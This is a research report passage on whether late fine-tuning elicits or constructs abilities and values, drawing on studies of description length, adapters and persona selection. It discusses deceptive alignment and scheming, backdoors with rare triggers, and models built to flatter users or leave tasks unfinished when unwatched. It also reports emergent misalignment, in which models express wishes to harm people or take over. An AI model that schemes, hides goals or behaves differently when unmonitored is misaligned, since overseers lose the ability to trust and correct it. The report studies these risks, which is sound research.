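The protocol in which Alice sends Bob compressed labels measures how many bits the labels take, but some of those bits may be noise that the model never learns to predict. Donoway and colleagues subtract them. Excess description length (EDL) is

EDL is the total bits for the n training labels on the first pass, minus n times the final model's average bits per label on new examples.

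The second term is the description length of n labels once the model is trained. The difference measures how much the model has learned that helps it predict new examples.

Suppose two models start at chance on questions with four answers, where each label takes 2 bits, and both end at 0.15 bits per label after 1,000 questions. The first model's labels average 1 bit over the first 100 questions and 0.15 after that, for a total of 235 bits. Subtracting the 150 bits that 1,000 labels would take at the final rate leaves an EDL of 85 bits. The second model makes no progress for 600 questions, then averages 1 bit over the next 200 and 0.15 over the last 200. Its labels take 1,430 bits, so its EDL is 1,280 bits. The two models would have the same scores before and after training.

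Donoway and colleagues expect the quick pattern when training elicits an ability and the slow one when it teaches an ability. They describe three signs:

| | Eliciting | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per example as the dataset grows | falls throughout | may rise at first |
| Total EDL for a given improvement | small | large |
| EDL per trained number above which an adapter does worse than full fine-tuning | about 0.01 to 0.1 bits | more than 1 bit |

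The quick learner in the example has an EDL per question of 0.85 bits after 100 questions and 0.085 after 1,000. The slow learner's EDL per question is zero after 600 questions, because the model still predicts no better than chance, and 1.6 bits after 800. A rise like this is likely when a task has many separate parts. If the task depends on 100 facts and each example shows one at random, seeing every fact takes 519 examples on average.

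*Bits That Count* reports that these patterns reliably separate the two cases across several model families and tasks ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. The most convincing evidence comes from changing what the model knows beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, changed a later task from teaching to eliciting and cut the information it needed by a factor of 10 to 100. When they shuffled the labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing to learn.

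The limits on adapters roughly fit other results. The teaching limit is of the same order as the 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter that Tan and colleagues measured when adapters memorized random text. For an eliciting task with an EDL of 100 bits, the lower limit would require 1,000 to 10,000 trained parameters. That is similar to the thousands to tens of thousands of random parameters that closed 95% of the gap to full fine-tuning in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. But the 100 bits are only an example, and Donoway and colleagues say the limits still lack a theoretical explanation.

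EDL can mislead because it measures how much a model learned, not where the content came from. Teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris takes a few dozen bits, so it would look like elicitation even though the link is new. A backdoor with a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the average over ordinary inputs. Format can also distort the measurement. If every answer has to begin with the same phrase, the model learns the phrase within a few examples, and EDL per example spikes and then falls whether or not the model has the underlying ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. Their theory has so far covered only supervised training, so it doesn't apply directly to the 13-number update, which came from reinforcement learning.

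### One constant push

Selecting an ability might not require a different change for each input. Gröger and colleagues tested this by splitting what a trained LoRA adapter does into a constant part and a part that varies. If ΔW is the adapter's change to a weight matrix and z(x) is the vector that enters the matrix for input x, the adapter adds

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ),

where μ is the average of z(x) over many inputs. The first term is the same for every input. The researchers kept only that term, or removed it and kept the rest, and measured how much of the adapter's gain over the base model survived.

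This test covered 18 models and 26 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were ordinary tasks with labeled answers, four were traits, such as answering in French, and three were simple transformations, such as repeating the last word of the input. The other two were arbitrary maps that the model could only learn from the adaptation data. One was a cipher that replaced the first letter of the input, and the other matched each first letter to an unrelated word. The table shows the share of the gain that survived.

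| Benchmarks | Constant part only | Constant part removed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher | 84% | 33% |
| Lookup table | 64% | 19% |

The constant part did well everywhere, but on the tasks, the varying part alone also produced most of the gain. So the constant part was sufficient for most of the gain there, but not necessary.

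They also trained constants directly, using the shift adapters that failed to learn the vowel rule. Average accuracy over the 17 tasks was 62.0% for the base models, 74.6% with shift adapters and 74.5% with LoRA adapters of rank 8. On algebra word problems, it rose from 29.7% to 39.2% with the shift and 38.2% with LoRA. Each shift improved only its own task, and on the other 16 it had about the same effect as a random vector of equal size.

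Gröger and colleagues take all this as evidence that the base already had the abilities. But if a constant push could only select, it should have failed on the cipher and the lookup table. It kept 74% of the gain on these two maps, not far below the 85% it kept on the tasks. It kept 84% on the cipher alone, so nearly all of the difference comes from the lookup table. The difference is also smaller than the effect of how μ was estimated. The researchers used the last token of each input, and averaging over all the input's tokens would have lowered the figure for the tasks from 85% to 70%.

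The gap is modest because a constant vector can carry payload. Later layers receive the vector together with the input, so they can use it to look up different answers for different inputs. A shift adapter can hold hundreds of thousands of bits, while a table of 26 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 400.

Shift adapters could hold about 200 table entries. Those trained on 500 entries got only 115 right. LoRA adapters got about 95% of a 500-entry table right, but their constant part kept only 14% of the gain, compared with 76% for a 100-entry table. So the gap becomes large once the table no longer fits into a constant.

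Another experiment separated a table's content from the ability to look things up in it. The researchers trained 24 shift adapters on 24 different tables with the same keys, then averaged them. With only this average applied, a model responded as if it were looking something up, but it had no table to draw on and invented an entry 98% of the time. With the average in place, the researchers then trained a second vector on a new table. With only the second vector, the model wrote ordinary text. With both, it answered from whichever table the second vector had been trained on. Both vectors were constant, but the average mostly selected an operation, while the second vector supplied new content.

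A constant push is therefore evidence of selection only if it works on inputs that the training data didn't cover. The researchers include this requirement in their definition. They trained shift adapters on 8 of the lookup table's 26 letters. The models then correctly answered 28% of prompts beginning with those letters and 0.1% of prompts beginning with other letters. For the cipher, the figures were 69% and zero. By contrast, training on 8 examples of a trait produced 59% of the gain from training on 80, measured entirely on new instructions.

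The test inputs also have to be new in the respect that matters. In the main experiment, the test prompts for the cipher and the table were new, but their first letters had all occurred in training, which is why the scores could be so high. The earlier first-letter rule, whose table was also payload, has the same problem.

A constant vector can also fail to reproduce a behavioral change when the base network does have the ability. Worked examples in a prompt change no weights, so the original network does all the computing, but their effect on its internal vectors depends more on the input than the effect of LoRA adapters does. When Gröger and colleagues put four examples of a transformation into the prompt, the constant part of the examples' effect kept only 46% of the gain, compared with 89% for LoRA adapters trained in the same runs.

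The same behavior may come about in different ways at different points in training. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA adapters could make OLMo-2-7B answer in 40 to 42 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but their constant part alone produced none. After 105 billion tokens, the constant part alone produced 37 to 40. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the ability formed between these points. This is plausible because the count only required answers in the right script, and an adapter could perhaps teach a model to write Thai letters before the model knew any Thai.

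### Ease of learning against controls

A network that already has a behavior should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. Limited-parameter fine-tuning, described earlier, tests this by training a random fraction p of an adapter's parameters on blatant examples of the behavior and comparing the result with controls. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, the measure of success is

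recovered share = (score with a fraction p trained) / (score with all parameters trained).

The controls are either other models trained on the same examples or the same model trained on other behaviors.

This test was run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. An earlier search over many prompts had found some that triggered this behavior, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviors. The difference appeared only when an intermediate number of parameters was trained, because training too few taught the model none of the behaviors and training every parameter taught it all three.

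They also built five models with known hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user or leaving a task unfinished. Each showed its behavior only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten standard attacks using planted text or unusual personas failed to distinguish these models from matched controls. After fine-tuning with 5% of the parameters, without the trigger, each model showed its hidden behavior more strongly than its control did.

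In those five models, "already present" means that the researchers had put the behavior in by earlier fine-tuning. The same is true of seven more models that another group had prepared. The false claims about code could come from pretraining or from the developers' later training. The test compares a network with controls at one point in time, so it can't show when the behavior arose, though repeating it on earlier checkpoints might.

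The control results also show that the method detects tendencies rather than abilities. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of an adapter was enough to bring this out in other settings. Making it answer English questions in Greek took at least 25%. A model of that size can surely write Greek, so needing more of the adapter doesn't mean that training had to construct the language. Qwen may have learned the two control behaviors slowly because its safety training worked against them, not because it lacked the abilities they required.

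A positive result also doesn't show that a network has exactly the behavior in the examples. For the seven models from the other group, the researchers used examples that were related to the hidden behavior but not the same as it. For instance, a model trained to be skeptical of AI regulation learned to dismiss safety checks more easily than its control did. The method also doesn't work equally well for all behaviors, since all five models in the first group, including the one trained to be lazy, had trouble learning laziness with few parameters.

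### Applying the tests to four changes

Nobody has run all five tests on the same change, so most verdicts in the table below come from related experiments. For instance, the entry for an arbitrary cipher on a random base relies on the finding that adapters store random text about equally well on random and pretrained networks. The backdoor makes a model answer in German.

The verdicts for mathematics apply only to short training runs.

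| Test | Factual edit | Backdoor | Gain in mathematics | Arbitrary cipher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random base | New link, but the base must supply the names and their use (inferred) | New trigger, but the base must supply German (inferred) | Selection of something in the base, perhaps partly just English | Construction (inferred) |
| Different receiver | Construction: a sentence stating the fact also works in other models (inferred) | New trigger if the data spell it out, selection of German (inferred) | No verdict: a stored table would also fit only one model (inferred) | Construction: all 18 models learned it from examples |
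| Bits absorbed | Looks like selection, wrongly, because the fact is short (inferred) | Looks like selection, wrongly, if the trigger is rare (inferred) | Either, depending on what the model learned before | Construction: the bits grow with the number of letters (inferred) |
| Constant push on new inputs | Construction: it supplies no other new facts (inferred) | New trigger, selection of German (inferred) | Selection on algebra problems | Construction: it fails on new letters |
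| Ease of learning | Construction, unless the model sometimes gave that answer before (inferred) | Selection if someone planted the behavior earlier | Selection, but without control models (inferred) | Construction (inferred) |

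## Can late training on little data give a model values, or only point to ones it has?

After pretraining a language model, developers train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. According to a common argument, this later training can't give the model new values and can only bring out values it already has. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment training, the part of post-training that developers use to shape a model's values, is small.
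2. Small changes only select things the network already contains.
3. Therefore, the finished model's values come from pretraining.

A model's values, for this purpose, are the ends that its choices consistently favor across many situations.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about knowledge, abilities and answer formats rather than values, so it doesn't directly support this argument, although it sounds as if it does. A model can write in lowercase on request, for example, whatever its values are. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write of "adapting" models rather than "aligning" them to avoid suggesting that the hypothesis is about values.

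### How small is alignment training?

A thousand examples can turn a pretrained model into a decent assistant, but developers now use far more. Olmo 3's post-training data contains 45 billion tokens. Even if compressed to 3 bits per token, the data would take up about 17 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes of weights in the 7-billion-parameter model. The size of the dataset therefore puts no useful limit on how much this training could have added.

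Most of that data probably teaches skills such as math and coding, so the part that deals with values may be much smaller. But training on skills can change values too. In the best-known example, training on insecure code made a model express a wish to harm people. The first premise therefore has to cover all of post-training, including the parts that nobody intended to affect values.

Computation is harder to compare because developers of the leading models seldom publish how much each stage uses. Marks, Lindsey and Olah write in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that post-training "scaled up substantially" in 2025, but they give no figures. The first premise may hold for a short final stage that trains a model's character, but it is doubtful for post-training as a whole and becomes less plausible as reinforcement learning grows.

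### Do small changes to values only select?

A short message can carry only a little arbitrary content, but that may be enough to specify a new value. Suppose a developer trains a model to steer customers toward one brand of tea. Picking one brand out of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. The base network already has the brand's name and can write a recommendation, but it has no preference for this brand. Like the edit that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the training adds a new link and relies on the base network for everything else.

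*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a less direct way to add such links. The researchers trained a model on stories in which characters show a distinctive behavior after a trigger, such as an instruction not to recommend something. When acting as an assistant, the model took on the behavior of the more assistant-like character. It did so even when the trigger came in the user's first message, though less often than in longer conversations. The stories added the link between that kind of character and the behavior to a base model that presumably already represented which characters resemble an assistant.

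Long training runs can also build goal-directed behavior through computation, as AlphaZero's did. For language models, Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Models in one study struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining, but small models in another seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

The second premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that a small change can't add a large body of new values that the base model doesn't help specify. A small change can still add a simple preference or a new combination of familiar values.

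The conclusion is also ambiguous. If a base network can imitate 1,000 kinds of character equally well, ten bits of later training can pick one, but the details of that character come from pretraining. For example, the reversed sign in the story-writing experiment took about one bit to specify, and it determined whether the model wrote cheerful or obscene stories.

### A goal as a pointer

The idea that a model might store a goal as a pointer is older than today's chatbots. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one that training rewards. They describe three ways in which such a network could come to do well by the training objective:

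- In internal alignment, training writes the full training objective into the network's own objective.
- In corrigible alignment, the network has a model of the training objective as part of its picture of the world, and training changes its own objective to "point to" that model.
- In deceptive alignment, the network also has a model of the training objective, but it keeps a different objective and cooperates only to avoid modification.

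Corrigible alignment can have a much shorter description than internal alignment. An internally aligned network has to contain the entire objective from the start, while a corrigibly aligned network has a pointer to the objective and can work out parts of it from its surroundings each time it runs. For example, if the objective is to do what a particular customer would like, the pointer only needs to specify the customer and the idea of liking something, and the network can learn the customer's tastes later.

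Deceptive alignment saves the same bits as corrigible alignment, since a deceptive network also infers the training objective from its surroundings. A preference for short descriptions therefore favors both over internal alignment, but we can't use it to predict which of the two we would get. Corrigible alignment also requires a model of the training objective to point to. Hubinger and colleagues worried that by the time a network has one, it may already have an objective of its own and a reason to protect it.

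Pretraining may change that order, because a language model learns a great deal about what people value from predicting text, before anyone trains it to pursue goals. Carlsmith (2023) warns in *Scheming AIs* that a model with this much knowledge may also be close to understanding that it is in training, which would leave little time to shape its goals first.

### How much do a few bits matter?

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of simplicity that closely match the two measures in this report. One is the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code. The other is the number of parameters the network uses to implement the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

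Carlsmith thinks that once a model has the relevant concepts, pointing to one of them takes little of the model's capacity. If a network represents a million concepts, a pointer to any of them takes about 20 bits. A model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits, so if one goal needs ten bits more than another, the difference is less than a billionth of the model's capacity.

Whether ten bits matter depends on why training would favor simple goals. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses. If that is why, ten bits hardly matter. But some evidence also suggests that randomly chosen network weights are more likely to implement simple functions. If each extra bit halved the chance that training starts near a goal, ten bits would reduce that chance by a factor of 1,024.

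Training could still overcome a factor of that size. Carlsmith considers schemers, models that behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, and supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough to cancel this disadvantage, and a large training run may have more than a million. (The figure of 2^100 is invented for the example.)

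This calculation assumes that the goals lead to different behavior in training. If a schemer and an honest model give the same answers to every training question, as they may, no number of training steps can separate them by their answers. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar problem for any unwanted objective simpler than the intended one. For each such objective, training has to include a situation where it leads to different behavior from the intended objective. There are about a million bit strings shorter than 20 bits, and the number doubles with every extra bit. A short pointer to the intended goal therefore helps, because fewer unwanted objectives can have shorter descriptions.

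### Missing and neighboring targets

A pointer can only be as good as the thing it points to. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly happening in a distant country, but the pictures don't make this obvious. The person ranks that world about as high as another without the genocide, even though they would strongly prefer the one without it.

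People care about things they can't see, and they think about them using their own concepts. An AI may have no matching concept, or several that match equally well. In the example, the rankings fit both "what this person values" and "what looks good to this person in pictures". Both descriptions are short, and they imply different rankings only when the person misses something. Human raters in ordinary training can miss things too.

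Language models probably have everyday moral concepts, because people often write about them. But a word such as "honest" covers several of them. One model might avoid only false statements, while another might also avoid true statements that mislead. If the training examples don't distinguish the two, the base network's associations determine which concept the model adopts.

An unwanted goal can also closely resemble the wanted one and have an equally short description. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model's goal is to collect gold coins during the current training episode. Without the time limit, the goal is even shorter to state, but it could give the model a reason to seek power after training. Nardo (2023) called a related problem the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Once training has specified a well-behaved character, its opposite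 may take only a few more bits to specify.

Marks and colleagues easily elicited an unwanted character from Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models. They asked it how it differed from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its reasoning, an unfinished sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, but it is a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model had probably seen it many times in pretraining.

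Finally, a model may not store its goal in any single place. The pointer picture assumes that training can swap the goal while leaving the rest of the network's planning intact. Carlsmith contrasts this with "messy" goal-directedness, in which aims, habits and skills are mixed together, as they often are in people. Changing what such a network pursues could require adjustments throughout it, so installing a new goal might take many bits even if the goal can be described in a few.

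### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the main experimental evidence that small changes can shift a model's values. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. When asked about unrelated things afterwards, it sometimes expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, while models trained on matched control data did not.

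Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with much less. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. A companion study by Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different data represented the misalignment along similar directions.

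The adapter's small size doesn't prove that it only points to values the model already has. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose MLP matrices have 5,120 × 13,824 entries. A rank-one adapter on one of these matrices trains 18,944 numbers, or about 300,000 bits at 16 bits each. Adapters trained on random text reached a storage rate of 2 bits per trained number. At that rate, this adapter could hold about 38,000 bits, or about two pages of plain text, which is enough to describe a villain in some detail.

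The content of the training data is stronger evidence. Examples of risky financial advice contain no instructions for answering questions about other subjects, so the base model must have supplied most of what the model did there. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the misalignment inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, they found the pattern of activity that controlled it most strongly, and making that pattern stronger or weaker made the model more or less misaligned. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

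The examples show only bad advice about money, but a rule limited to money takes longer to describe than "give harmful answers" because it includes a condition. If finance is one of 1,000 equally likely subjects, that condition takes about ten more bits. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on the mechanism, which found that narrow harmful training moves a model more easily toward general misalignment than toward misalignment confined to the training subject. The difference in description length is only a possible reason, and in one of the backdoor experiments described earlier, the model learned a narrower condition than the researchers had expected.

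### What spreads, and how firmly?

Askin and colleagues tested which subjects and tasks the misalignment spreads to. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing) to make a grid of twelve cells. They fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one cell at a time, with 4,100 training prompts per cell, and tested it on all twelve.

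Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine also tended to tutor badly in finance. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. Some prompts also give the model more opportunity to do harm. It is hard, for example, to write a coherent but harmful summary of a math passage. Apart from this difference in opportunity, we would expect the task to matter less if the fine-tuning had simply switched on one malicious character.

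They then repeated the experiment without any human characters. They trained a small network from scratch on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid kinds of answer, and labeled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was harmful. After training the network to give aligned answers everywhere, they fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers in one cell. This still affected other cells, and the effect again depended more on the task than on the subject. So training can spread a change widely through any structure that tasks share, whether or not that structure resembles a personality.

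Rao and colleagues tested how robust the effect is. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

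The first round of risky advice produced emergent misalignment. Forty safe examples then seemed to remove most of it, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again, so the apparent fix had depended partly on the difference in length.

Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal sign of the change. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned suddenly as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn at about step 200 of the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior, and later rounds had no clear turn. They saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, so the misalignment appeared mostly in answers to harmless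 questions.

The study reproduced the original effect, using one base model and mainly one dataset. It casts more doubt on claims about how quickly and permanently a model recovers than on the claim that narrow training can have broad effects. Askin and colleagues also found that aligned data from almost any cell of their grid brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. The result on answer length is a reason to check whether other superficial differences between the datasets explain such recoveries.

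### The assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose a general explanation, the persona selection model. A network has to learn to imitate many kinds of authors and characters, called personas, to predict text by many different people. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Marks and colleagues credit the basic idea to many earlier writers.

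In the strictest version, fine-tuning acts like evidence about which character is speaking. Each example raises the probability of the characters that would have written it:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example under character A / probability under character B).

Suppose a malicious character starts out a million times less likely than a helpful one, but is 100 times as likely to write a certain kind of insecure code. Three independent examples of that code make the two equally likely, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million, and a fourth makes the malicious character 100 times as likely. Real fine-tuning usually needs many more examples, because each step changes the weights only slightly and the examples resemble one another. But the calculation shows how little evidence can be enough if both characters are already in the network.

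This account also explains inoculation prompting. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. A helpful character would write insecure code on request, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to act as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

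Other evidence comes from comparing networks before and after post-training. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the network's internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base network, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personality traits form early in pretraining and can still strengthen or weaken those traits after post-training. This shows that the network keeps its representation of a trait through post-training, but not that the finished model's tendency to display the trait came from pretraining.

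Changing the pretraining data is a more direct test. Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving either badly or well to the pretraining text. After post-training, the assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. The third step of the argument is therefore at least partly right, since pretraining text can affect a model's later values.

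If values come from pretraining, they may not form a consistent whole. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many people's personas. The Assistant could then have values nobody intended.

### Objections to the persona account

One reader who commented on the version of *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or inexperienced, and very few are malicious. If training on such code had left the model friendly, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred an incompetent but well-meaning programmer. The reader wanted predictions made in advance.

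Someone defended the inference, replying that the training examples contain security holes inserted for no apparent reason, which looks more like malice than carelessness. The reader answered that many examples involve shortcuts lazy programmers take, but conceded that the experiment with old bird names is harder to explain away, since people who use 19th-century names mostly lived in the 19th century. In a further reply, someone estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file when nobody had asked for that.

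Marks and colleagues themselves doubt that the Assistant character explains everything a trained model does. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict the result of a coin toss in a text where a user tosses the coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one case, the model gave a probability of 88% to the result that selected the preferred task and 1% to the other. The base model typically gave each about 50%. Since the model was continuing the user's words rather than the Assistant's, post-training had changed more than how it portrays the Assistant.

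They also describe how a system could acquire an aim that none of its characters has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn a simple mechanism that switches to whichever persona is holding the user's attention. Each persona could be sincere while the system as a whole pursues engagement. The switch might have a very short description, but the aim it produces would be new.

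*I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a LessWrong post on artificial superintelligence, raises a different objection, about more capable models. It accepts that today's models may get their values through a pointer to a persona that mostly resembles a type of human. But no pretraining text comes from a benevolent superintelligence, so there is no such persona to point to. Reinforcement learning would have to build the new abilities, and the post argues that this process differs too much from human growth to preserve human values.

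Some commenters disagreed. One expected traits reinforced throughout training to persist as a model improves, especially if developers keep alternating skill training with character training. Others suggested adding stories about benevolent superintelligent machines to the training data. The post's defenders replied that such stories show how a human author imagines a superintelligence, and that this need not influence how a real one behaves.

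Long training could also leave the pointer in place and change what it points to. A commenter on the persona selection essay quotes *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which this happens to a model trained to be "honest". Further training rewards success at difficult tasks, and the model's concept of honesty gradually shifts to allow convenient exceptions. The model would still describe itself as honest, so a test that only looked for that description might miss the change.

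### Easy to set and easy to move

If a base network represents good values well, pointing to them is an attractive way to align a model. Nobody can write down everything that being considerate involves, but a few examples may be enough to pick out a considerate character whose details the network learned from millions of pages. Marks and colleagues recommend adding good role models to the pretraining data, which can give developers better characters to point to. They also recommend studying how the network represents deceptive people in ordinary text. If the finished model reuses those representations, researchers can use them to look for deception in it.

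The same ease is a weakness if someone else can train the model. A few thousand examples of bad advice can make a well-behaved model misaligned, even if none of them describes a malicious character. Developers can also cause this by accident when they train a model on flawed code or reward it for passing badly designed tests.

A value can have a short description without being fragile. By the index argument, a behavior takes few bits to specify when many nearby settings of the weights produce it, so it should tolerate random changes well. That tolerance may not extend to deliberate training, which isn't random, and many nearby settings may also produce an unwanted character.

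How easily someone can move a model depends on the length of the change from its present values to different ones, which isn't the length of the change that installed them. The two are related by

K(bad | good) ≤ K(bad | base) + K(base | good),

up to a small correction, where "good" and "bad" are the network after two different kinds of late training. If the good values are in a separate adapter, anyone with the files can remove it with a one-line instruction, so the last term is close to zero. A model with good values is then at most slightly harder to describe a path away from than the base was. If developers have merged the change into the weights, undoing it exactly may take a long message, but someone who only wants different behavior doesn't need to undo it exactly.
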